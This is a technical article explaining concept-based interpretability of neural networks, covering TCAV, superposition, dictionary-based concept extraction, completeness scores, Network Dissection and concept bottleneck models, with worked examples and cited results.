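# Extracting Human-Understandable Concepts from Neural Networks

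## What a concept is and how it is used to explain a model

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing what a neural network does in terms people already use, such as "stripes" or "complaint about the service", rather than pixels or raw numbers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically from examples. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading the weights. Concept-based methods instead examine the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. They look for patterns that correspond to recognisable things and use them to explain the network's behaviour. Concept extraction means finding these patterns in a trained network, or having a network learn them, without a person specifying each one. Researchers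 disagree about how best to extract concepts and how to judge the results.

### Activations and directions

Two classifiers can serve as examples. The first, ResNet50, is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given a picture, it returns a score for each of its categories, such as "zebra" or "shovel". The second is a version of the language model RoBERTa that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues studied it, among other networks, in *COCKATIEL* (2023).

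Both networks compute in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, or numbers that stand for the words, combines them according to its weights, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces the scores. A network's activation at a layer is the list of numbers it computes there for one input, and each position in the list is roughly a neuron.

A layer with $m$ neurons represents each input as a list of $m$ numbers, or a point in $m$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the direction for "stripes" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A photograph with the activation (2, 1, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0 for stripes. A single neuron is also a direction, with one proportion equal to 1 and the rest 0.

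The claim that directions have meaning is empirical. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds on results of this kind and treats an activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists counterexamples to this view and calls it a useful approximation for some settings.

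Here, a concept is a pattern in a network's activations, usually a direction, that is meant to represent one thing a person could recognise. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any distinct and reusable unit of information in the network, whether or not people can describe it. The narrower sense suits explanation, but a network may also compute with things that are not on any list of concepts people could recognise.

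### What a heatmap leaves out

The older way of explaining a classifier is to highlight the parts of its input that most affect its output. For an image, a saliency map computes how much a small change to each pixel would change the score for "zebra", and marks the pixels with the largest effect. For text, the equivalent method removes one word at a time and marks the words whose removal changes the score most.

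A common criticism of such a map is that it shows which parts of an input influenced a network's output but not what the network recognized in them. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50 labelled a "shovel". The heatmap marks the influential regions but doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's method found two influential concepts, which the researchers interpreted as "dirt", common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow. If this interpretation is right, the network mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants, which makes the error easier to understand. Similarly, a heatmap of a film review could mark the word "long" without showing whether the network took it as a complaint about the running time or as praise for a long career.

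Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested the complaint in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the object or the text. Fifty people saw heatmaps from two of these networks and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

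This experiment tested only two kinds of heatmap on one artificial task, and heatmaps can still be useful. In a later experiment by Fel and colleagues, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the answers of a husky-or-wolf classifier about a third more accurately than people who had received no explanation. On a harder task, telling kit foxes from red foxes, no heatmap improved people's predictions compared with no explanation.

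### From concepts to an explanation

Most concept-based explanations are produced in four steps: extract the concepts, describe them, score their importance, and present the result. The two classifiers were explained using much the same steps.

To explain the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues gathered photographs that the network itself labels "chain saw". They used the network's labels because they wanted to understand the model, including its errors, and not the people who labelled the data. They cut the photographs into crops, recorded each crop's activation at one layer, and used an algorithm to look for a small set of directions that could be added together to rebuild those activations. Jourdan and colleagues did the same with whole reviews or single sentences, at the last layer before classification. Extraction can take other forms. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial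 Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) describes a bird classifier whose concepts might be an attribute named in advance by a person ("beak"), a cluster of green birds grouped by the network, a piece of a training photograph, or a phrase such as "a bird with bright feathers".

An extracted direction is a list of numbers, so people usually work out what it represents by looking at the inputs that score highest along it. For "chain saw", the top crops seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For the film reviews, Jourdan and colleagues also removed words or clauses from a sentence and measured how far the concept's strength fell, to find the words that contribute most to it. A person, or now often a language model, can then write a short description of the concept.

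The importance step is needed because a direction can be easy to recognise but have no effect on the output. Both teams randomly weakened the concepts, fed the altered activations through the rest of the network, and calculated how much of the resulting variation in the output each concept accounted for. For example, jeans may appear in many chain saw photographs, and this calculation estimates whether they affect the network's chain saw score.

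The final explanation gives the user a ranked list of concepts for a class, with examples of each. For a single photograph, Fel and colleagues add a heatmap for each concept to show where it appears. Jourdan and colleagues colour the words of a review by the concept they belong to.

### Scoring importance with TCAV

The best-known way to score a concept's importance is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced. A person chooses a concept, such as "striped", and TCAV measures whether the model's prediction of a class, such as "zebra", depends on it.

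The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at some layer $l$. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ for the concept $C$, here "striped", is the vector perpendicular to that boundary (its normal vector), pointing from the random side to the striped side.

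Next comes the effect on the output. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activation of an input $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for class $k$. If the activation moves a very small distance along the concept vector, the score for the class changes at the rate

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l .$$

A positive value means that a little more "striped" would raise the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of all the inputs in the class, $X_k$, for which the value is positive:

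$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

If 900 out of 1,000 zebra photographs have a positive value, the score is 0.9.

A linear classifier will return a vector for any two sets of pictures, including two random ones, so the vector for a concept may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The concepts that passed this test were often unsurprising, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others exposed a bias, such as the relevance of "female" to the class "apron". Using thirty photographs per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, presumably because someone is usually holding the dumbbell. In the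 experiment with captions, where the right answer was approximately known, the TCAV scores matched it closely.

The score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that slightly raises every zebra score gets the same 1.0 as one that determines the prediction. It also tests only one concept at a time. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the one that drives it remains undiscovered. They therefore also measure completeness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the concepts can recover together.

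### Why not read the neurons?

Researchers have found neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Polysemantic neurons make a model harder to explain, because a reader learns very little from knowing that one is active.

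The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions that represent them overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

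Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an input that contains only one feature, at strength 1, also registers at about 0.31 on each of the two features beside it. This interference is tolerable if the features rarely occur together. Larger layers have room for far more features. A space with $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. When a layer has many more feature directions than dimensions, most of them cannot line up with a neuron, and each neuron responds to many concepts.

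Because of this argument, many researchers stopped interpreting single neurons and began looking for directions instead. It remains a hypothesis about real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and Barez and colleagues cite later work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

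### Readable and faithful

It is easy to confuse a concept's readability with its faithfulness. A concept is readable if people can recognise it, describe it, and apply the description to new cases. It is faithful if it matches what the model computes, whether or not it is readable.

An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong. Kim and colleagues found an example in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, where some of their concept vectors at one layer gave "dotted" a high score for zebras. An explanation that mentioned dots would have been clear but incorrect, because the result did not hold when the test was repeated with other random photographs. A polysemantic neuron has the opposite problem. The neuron that responds to city names, date formats and other unrelated things is a working part of the network, and a report that it raised a certain score can be true, but no short description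 would let a person predict what else activates it. Better descriptions might not always help. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on some chemical structure that human scientists do not yet understand.

An explanation can also be faithful to a network whose reasoning is wrong. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and found that for mild cases it gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The same network often graded mild cases as moderate. Using this concept for mild cases was a medical mistake, but the network was apparently making it, and an explanation that left it out would have hidden the fault.

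### Three tests

Researchers measure how well people understand concepts and explanations in several ways, and three tests recur.

In the intruder test, a person sees several examples of a concept and one outsider, and has to pick the outsider. The test goes back to *Reading Tea Leaves*, in which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people six words at a time, such as dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, so a random guess was right one time in six. Versions for neural networks often use five items. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, for example, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mix four passages of text that activate a concept with one that does not, so a random guess is right 20% of the time.

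The simulation score measures how well a written description of a unit predicts the unit's activations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. A language model receives the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each word or piece of a word. EleutherAI, a research group, summarises the score as the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

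In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a person is given an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. The prediction concerns the model's output, not any one concept. The experimenters have to hide the model's answer, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did. They should also include enough of the model's errors that people cannot succeed by giving the true answer, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) did. If the model gives two answers equally often, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

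### Five ways to get readable concepts

There are five main approaches to finding concepts that people can understand. In the first, people or a language model list the concepts in advance, and researchers look for each one in the network or build the network around them. The second uses a mathematical method, such as a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into parts, on the view that a good enough method will find parts that people recognise. The third trains the extractor by rewarding it when a person, or a stand-in for one, can understand what it finds. The fourth uses a language model to describe the activations directly in words. The fifth is to interpret the neurons as they are. Superposition seemed to rule this out, but the idea has regained some support, since Barez and colleagues report recent findings that the wide inner layers of language models are more interpretable than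 expected.

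## Why an explanation can be no better than its concepts

Most of these approaches produce a set of concepts, and the later steps of an explanation can only describe, score and present what is in that set. If the concepts fail to capture something the network uses, the explanation cannot include it. Readers also learn almost nothing from the importance score of a concept they cannot recognise, however exact the score is. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the quality of the available concepts from how well an explanation communicates them.

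ACE, an early extraction method for image classifiers, cuts photographs into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and scores each group with TCAV. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) wanted each concept to be meaningful on its own, to have examples that resemble each other, and to matter to the prediction. They point out that ACE can meet these requirements only as well as its segmentation and grouping allow, and that it depends above all on activations reliably measuring similarity. If a segment includes both a zebra's flank and the grass behind it, no later step separates them.

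### A common formula

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse autoencoders all solve versions of the same problem. Run many inputs through the network and write their activations as the rows of a table $A$. The method looks for a dictionary $V$, with one concept direction per row, and a table of codes $U$, which records how strongly each concept is present in each input, so that

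$$A \approx UV .$$

For a single input, the rebuilt activation $\hat a$ is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its code: $\hat a = u_1v_1 + \dots + u_kv_k$.

All four methods choose $U$ and $V$ to make the squared difference between $A$ and $UV$ small, but under different rules. Clustering allows each input only one concept. PCA requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. NMF forbids negative numbers in $U$ and $V$. A sparse autoencoder computes the codes with a small network and allows only a few of them to be nonzero.

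Fel and colleagues measured the relative reconstruction error of the first three methods at the last layer before the output of three image classifiers. An error of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than returning zeros. All three methods lost a large part of the activations. PCA had errors of 0.54 to 0.73, NMF 0.57 to 0.75, and clustering 0.66 to 0.84. PCA was bound to do best because no other set of the same number of directions can give a smaller squared error.

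In the framework of Fel and colleagues, the importance step changes the codes $u$ and measures the effect on $g(uV)$, where $g$ is the rest of the network. The scores therefore reflect how the network responds to the rebuilt activation $uV$, which may differ from how it responds to the real one.

### From reconstruction error to output error

Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activation, $w\cdot a+b$, as it usually is after the last layer. Replacing the real activation with the rebuilt one changes the score by

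$$|w\cdot a-w\cdot\hat a| = |w\cdot(a-\hat a)| \le \|w\|\,\|a-\hat a\| .$$

The output error is at most the length of $w$ times the reconstruction error. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves this for average errors over many inputs and extends it to nonlinear outputs, replacing the length of $w$ with the fastest rate at which the output can change with the activation.

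A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees a small output error if $w$ is not very long. A large reconstruction error can still leave the output almost unchanged, because the lost part of an activation may lie in directions that hardly affect the output. Kůr and colleagues tested five extraction methods on ResNet50, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. At the last layer before the output, the error in the class scores was about a quarter of the bound. One step earlier, before the network averages over positions in the image, it was about a tenth.

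Training new output functions to recover the network's real scores from the codes reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the error probably came from information the codes did not contain.

### A merged concept

An activation with two numbers shows the problem. The first number measures stripes and the second measures grass. The zebra score has weights $w=(2,0)$, so it is twice the first number, and grass has no effect. Zebras often stand on grass, and the extractor returns a single concept that merges stripes and grass, $v=(0.8,0.6)$.

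A photograph of an empty meadow has the activation $a=(0,1)$. Its code is $a\cdot v=0.6$, and its rebuilt activation is $0.6\times(0.8,0.6)=(0.48,0.36)$, which includes stripes that are not in the photograph. The output layer turns this into a zebra score of $2\times0.48=0.96$. The explanation therefore shows the merged concept contributing 0.96 to the zebra score, but the network's score from the original activation is 0. The reconstruction error is 0.8, so the error in the score can be at most $2\times0.8=1.6$, and the actual error of 0.96 is within that bound.

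The importance step was correct. Setting the code to zero lowers the rebuilt score by exactly 0.96, and multiplying the code by the rate at which it changes the score gives the same answer, $0.6\times1.6=0.96$. Kůr and colleagues prove that such methods always agree when both the reconstruction and the output are linear. The contributions then account exactly for the rebuilt score, but they still differ from the real score by the error the reconstruction introduced.

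A perfect reconstruction can also leave the reader uninformed. A zebra on grass with the activation (0.8, 0.6) lies exactly along the merged concept, and the explanation gives the correct total of 1.6. But a reader who looks at the concept's examples sees striped animals on grass and cannot tell that the stripes account for the whole score.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found a similar case in trained networks. They generated pictures of shapes with various colours and textures, including a class of "striped triangles". When colour and shape varied independently, TCAV gave consistently high scores for this class only to "stripes" and "triangle". In another network, trained on pictures where triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar, and "red" also received a high score.

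The second network classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it was unlikely to be using red. This seems plausible but isn't certain, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in those pictures and a network could have used it as extra evidence without making errors. The researchers had chosen and labelled the concepts themselves, so merging is a problem for hand-picked concepts as well as automatically extracted ones.

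### Better importance scores

The accuracy of importance scores can depend on which concepts are being scored. Fel and colleagues compared eight importance methods, mostly adapted from methods for making heatmaps, on three tests. On all three, the scores were generally more accurate for concepts from later layers of ResNet50. The first test, C-Deletion, sets the concepts' codes to zero in order of importance and tracks how quickly the class score falls. C-Insertion starts with every code at zero and adds the concepts back. C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and checks whether the change in the score matches the group's total importance.

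At the last layer before the output, the contribution of concept $i$ is simply $u_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$, its code times its direction's effect on the score. Fel and colleagues prove that four methods get the best possible result there on all three tests:

- Gradient-times-input multiplies each code by the rate at which it changes the score.
- Integrated gradients adds up that rate as the codes grow from zero to their actual values.
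- Occlusion removes one concept at a time.
- RISE weakens concepts at random and averages the results.

Some of the other methods do worse. The plain gradient gives $v_i\cdot w$, which doesn't depend on how much of the concept is present. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies under small random changes. The gradient of a linear function is constant, so VarGrad gives every concept a score of zero.

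By these tests, the importance step at the last layer can't be improved, so a better explanation has to come from better concepts. But the tests can't identify bad concepts. They compare the network's outputs on different rebuilt activations, and the importance score of the merged zebra concept predicts those outputs perfectly.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Reconstruction error counts everything in the activation, including parts that make no difference to the output. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that counts only what the network needs for its accuracy. Write $s(x)$ for the list of an input's scores along the concept directions, $a(x)$ for its activation, and $g_c$ for the part of the network that turns an activation into the score for class $c$. The completeness of the concepts is

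$$\eta(v_1,\dots,v_k)=\frac{\sup_q P\big[y=\arg\max_c g_c(q(s(x)))\big]-r}{P\big[y=\arg\max_c g_c(a(x))\big]-r},$$

where $y$ is the true label, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $q$ is any function that turns the concept scores back into an activation. The researchers train a small neural network to serve as $q$. A completeness of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy above chance, and 0 means that they preserve none.

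In one experiment, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that sorts film reviews with 90% accuracy. If guessing is right half the time, a completeness of 0.97 means the network would still be about 89% accurate using only its scores for those four concepts.

Because the completeness test uses the true labels, it doesn't check whether the concepts reproduce the network's errors. Kůr and colleagues therefore measure how well concepts can recover the network's outputs instead. In their later review, Yeh and colleagues note that scores along even a random direction contain some information about the answer, so concepts can raise completeness without being the ones the network uses.

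ConceptSHAP, from the same 2019 paper, divides the completeness score among the concepts. For each set $S$ of the other concepts, it measures how much completeness rises when concept $i$ joins them, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{ConceptSHAP}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{v_i\}}\frac{(k-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{k!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{v_i\})-\eta(S)\big].$$

Here $C$ is the full set of $k$ concepts. With these weights, the result is each concept's contribution averaged over all the orders in which the concepts can be added.

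Some concepts are informative only in combination. Suppose a network answers "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the answer, so each has a completeness of 0 alone, but together they have a completeness of 1. Whichever concept is added second gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each 0.5. TCAV might miss both, because it only measures the effect of a small step along one concept.

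The formula is the Shapley value from game theory. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total completeness, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and if an analyst combines two completeness measures into a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.

Yeh and colleagues found that ConceptSHAP can rank concepts differently from other measures of importance. For the film reviews, a concept of milder criticism, with words such as "not" and "doesn't", scored 0.306, while a blunter one, with words such as "worst" and "awful", scored 0.280. But when the researchers added phrases from each concept to the end of reviews, the blunter phrases lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, and the milder ones only to 0.364. They suggest that the milder concept contributes more to completeness because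 it helps with weakly negative reviews, which are harder to classify.

### Complete but unreadable

Concepts can be complete without being readable. Suppose a better extractor finds stripes, (1, 0), and grass, (0, 1), as separate concepts. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are "stripes plus grass" and "grass minus stripes". These new concepts contain the same information, because rotating them back recovers the originals. The function $q$ in the completeness formula can undo the rotation, so the completeness score does not change. The same is true of any rotation in any number of dimensions.

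In the explanation for the empty meadow, the rotated concepts "stripes plus grass" and "grass minus stripes" contribute +1 and −1. The total is correctly zero, but these contributions make a picture of grass appear to contain strong evidence both for and against a zebra, when the network just found no stripes.

This argument holds exactly for the later review's version of completeness. The original version discards concept scores below a threshold, and a rotation can change which scores it discards.

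Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict assumptions, PCA maximises a close substitute for completeness, but they describe PCA's lack of readability as a major drawback. Their own extraction method therefore also rewards concepts that lie close to their nearest examples and differ from one another.

The researchers tested the new method on generated pictures containing up to fifteen shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Graduate students looked at the ten image patches nearest to each concept and named the shape they had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, but on average only 3.9 with PCA and 3.0 with ACE. One PCA concept had two shapes in all ten of its patches, much like the merged concept of stripes and grass. Only eight people tested each method, and the pictures were far simpler than photographs.

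Choosing the right directions therefore requires a further assumption. According to *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022), classical methods such as PCA and independent component analysis can provably recover the true concepts if these vary independently and do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Gaussian concepts are excluded because independent Gaussian values, once scaled to equal spread, look the same from every direction, so nothing in the data favours one set of axes over another. Independence is hard to meet in practice because concepts such as stripes and grass often occur together.

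### How far the limit reaches

In one sense, it follows from logic alone that an explanation can be no better than its concepts. If an explanation depends only on the codes, two inputs with the same codes must get the same explanation. A photograph with some stripes and no grass, $a=(0.75,0)$, has a code of 0.6 on the merged concept, the same as the empty meadow. The network gives the striped photograph a zebra score of 1.5 and the meadow a score of 0, but any explanation based on the code alone must be the same for both.

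In practice, explanations often use more than the codes. TCAV calculates its gradient at the network's real activation, and in a nonlinear network this gradient can depend on information that the dictionary lost. An analyst can also run both the real and the rebuilt activations through the network and compare the results. For the meadow, the real activation gives 0 and the rebuilt one gives 0.96. Kůr and colleagues describe multi-dimensional concept discovery, a method that keeps the remainder of the activation as an additional concept. If the output is linear, the contributions then add up to the real score.

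These checks can reveal that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, and by how much, but they don't provide the missing concept. An analyst with only the merged concept can discover that the explanation fails on meadows, yet cannot use that concept to say that stripes matter and grass does not. The available concepts therefore limit what an explanation can express, though the analyst may know more.

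Mediocre concepts can also be useful. The merged concept gives 1.28 to a picture of pure stripes, $a=(1,0)$, and 0.96 to the meadow. Both numbers are wrong, but their order is right, so a person could use them to predict which picture is more likely to be called a zebra. Similarly, the students who saw PCA's concepts still identified most of the relevant shapes.

Readers also see the input and can often guess the answer from it. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues had language models act as readers and predict text classifiers' answers. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, did well on several standard metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting those answers.

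*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) later found that concept quality made little difference when the classes had meaningful names. One classifier sorted short biographies by profession: dentist, physician or surgeon. For "dentist", a sparse autoencoder gave a concept described by words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD gave a concept that counted against the class and was described by "Scholarship" and "Professor". The reader's average score was 0.712 with either method.

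On several datasets, readers scored above 0.7 without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the readers must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts misled them too.

Hiding the class names creates a different problem. The researchers tried a fake explanation that only named the predicted class, and it beat all the real concept methods because it revealed which class each hidden label stood for.

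These results come from language models, and people may use explanations differently. The explanations helped most on an emotion dataset whose labels are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and where the readers did worse without help. Good concepts probably matter most when readers can't work out the answer for themselves.

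## Starting from concepts that people have already named

People can ensure that an explanation uses concepts they understand by choosing the concepts themselves. Radiologists already know what a bone spur is, and birdwatchers know what a curved beak is, so nobody has to work out what these concepts mean. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) add in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that a shared vocabulary lets experts correct a model. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the x-ray for a bone spur, they can correct that concept and see whether the prediction changes.

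Unlike TCAV, the methods below start from a whole list of named concepts and use it either to label the parts of a trained network or to build a new network around it.

### Labelling the units of a trained network

In a convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position in a picture. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with pictures in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, each an object, part, material, texture, scene or colour.

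For each unit $k$, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. The region above that level in a picture $x$ is $M_k(x)$, and the region that people marked as concept $c$ is $L_c(x)$. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

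The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equal-sized regions reach it when they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that the overlap doesn't show whether the unit plays the role in the network that its name suggests.

To check the automatic names, Bau and colleagues showed people the regions that most strongly activated each unit of a scene classifier. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by a person. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human-written names but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because the list of concepts had too few colours and textures. These figures leave out units that people had not been able to interpret.

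Bau and colleagues also randomly rotated the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, which confirms in a trained network that rotation can make units much less readable without losing information.

### Building a network around the list

A concept bottleneck model predicts the named concepts first and then uses only those predictions to choose its answer. Koh and colleagues write this as $\hat y=f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input into one score per concept and $f$ turns the scores into a prediction. They compared three ways to train the two parts:

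- Independent training teaches $f$ from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training teaches $g$ first, and then teaches $f$ from the scores that $g$ produces.
- Joint training teaches both at once by minimising the error in the answer plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical features. The joint model had an average error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the joint model used 112 attributes such as wing colour. It identified 80.1% of the birds, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network.

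Correcting the concepts helped too. Replacing just two of the predicted x-ray features with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so this experiment doesn't show how well a doctor would do with the model.

Training on the list also made the concepts easier to find. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to look for the bird attributes in an ordinary network, and the classifiers were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

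### Lists written by language models

Labelling thousands of pictures with concepts takes a lot of work. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) describes a less laborious approach that several groups have used. A language model such as GPT-3 writes phrases that describe each class, and a model trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, helps link those phrases to the network's activations. One such system, Label-free CBM, used about 4,500 phrases for ImageNet and classified 78.1% of the pictures correctly, compared with 80.9% for the original network.

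The phrases describe what is typical of a class, which may not be visible in a particular picture. Schrodi and colleagues show a photograph of a broom that Label-free CBM classified as a flute, partly because of the concept "mellow, flute-like sound". They counted how many of the five most important concepts were visible in each of eleven examples. The total was 14 out of 55 for Label-free CBM and 49 out of 55 for their own method. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and they did the counting themselves.

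### The labelled pictures also matter

Analysts also need pictures in which people have labelled the concepts, and two analysts with similar lists of concepts can get different explanations of the same network if they use different pictures. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained a classifier of 365 kinds of scene using two labelled collections, ADE20K and Pascal. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20K, but were plaything and road with Pascal.

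Network Dissection was also unstable. Of 123 units the researchers labelled with both collections, 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. TCAV's vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles when they came from different collections, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although the vectors from each collection detected their concepts well. The researchers suspect the cause is that concepts appear at different rates in the two collections. Dogs, for instance, are in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, but few suitable collections exist.

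Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the named concepts are simple enough to explain the classes. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a network's activations and scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right pictures above the others. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, with toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%) and three concepts that scored even lower.

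They argue that a network can't be recognising bathrooms by their toilets if toilets are harder for it to recognise. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a network can combine several unreliable clues to reach a more reliable conclusion. A linear classifier may also miss a concept that the network represents nonlinearly.

Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs with explanations of four possible classes. Some participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and the researchers treated the class that best fitted those marks as the participant's prediction of the model's answer. Others saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

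| Explanation | Median time per picture | Share of present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | not measured | 60.0% |

Most participants (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64, so the researchers recommend a maximum of 32. This is a rule of thumb rather than a measured limit, because predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and no participant tried the task with more than 32. Some lists written by language models are far longer, with thousands of phrases.

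### When a concept's name misleads

Suppose a bottleneck model scores "red wing" at 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for another. A reader would take both scores to mean that the bird has a red wing, but the second part of the model can learn to tell the species apart by the difference. Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information about the answer that the concept itself doesn't contain. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a concept called "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team.

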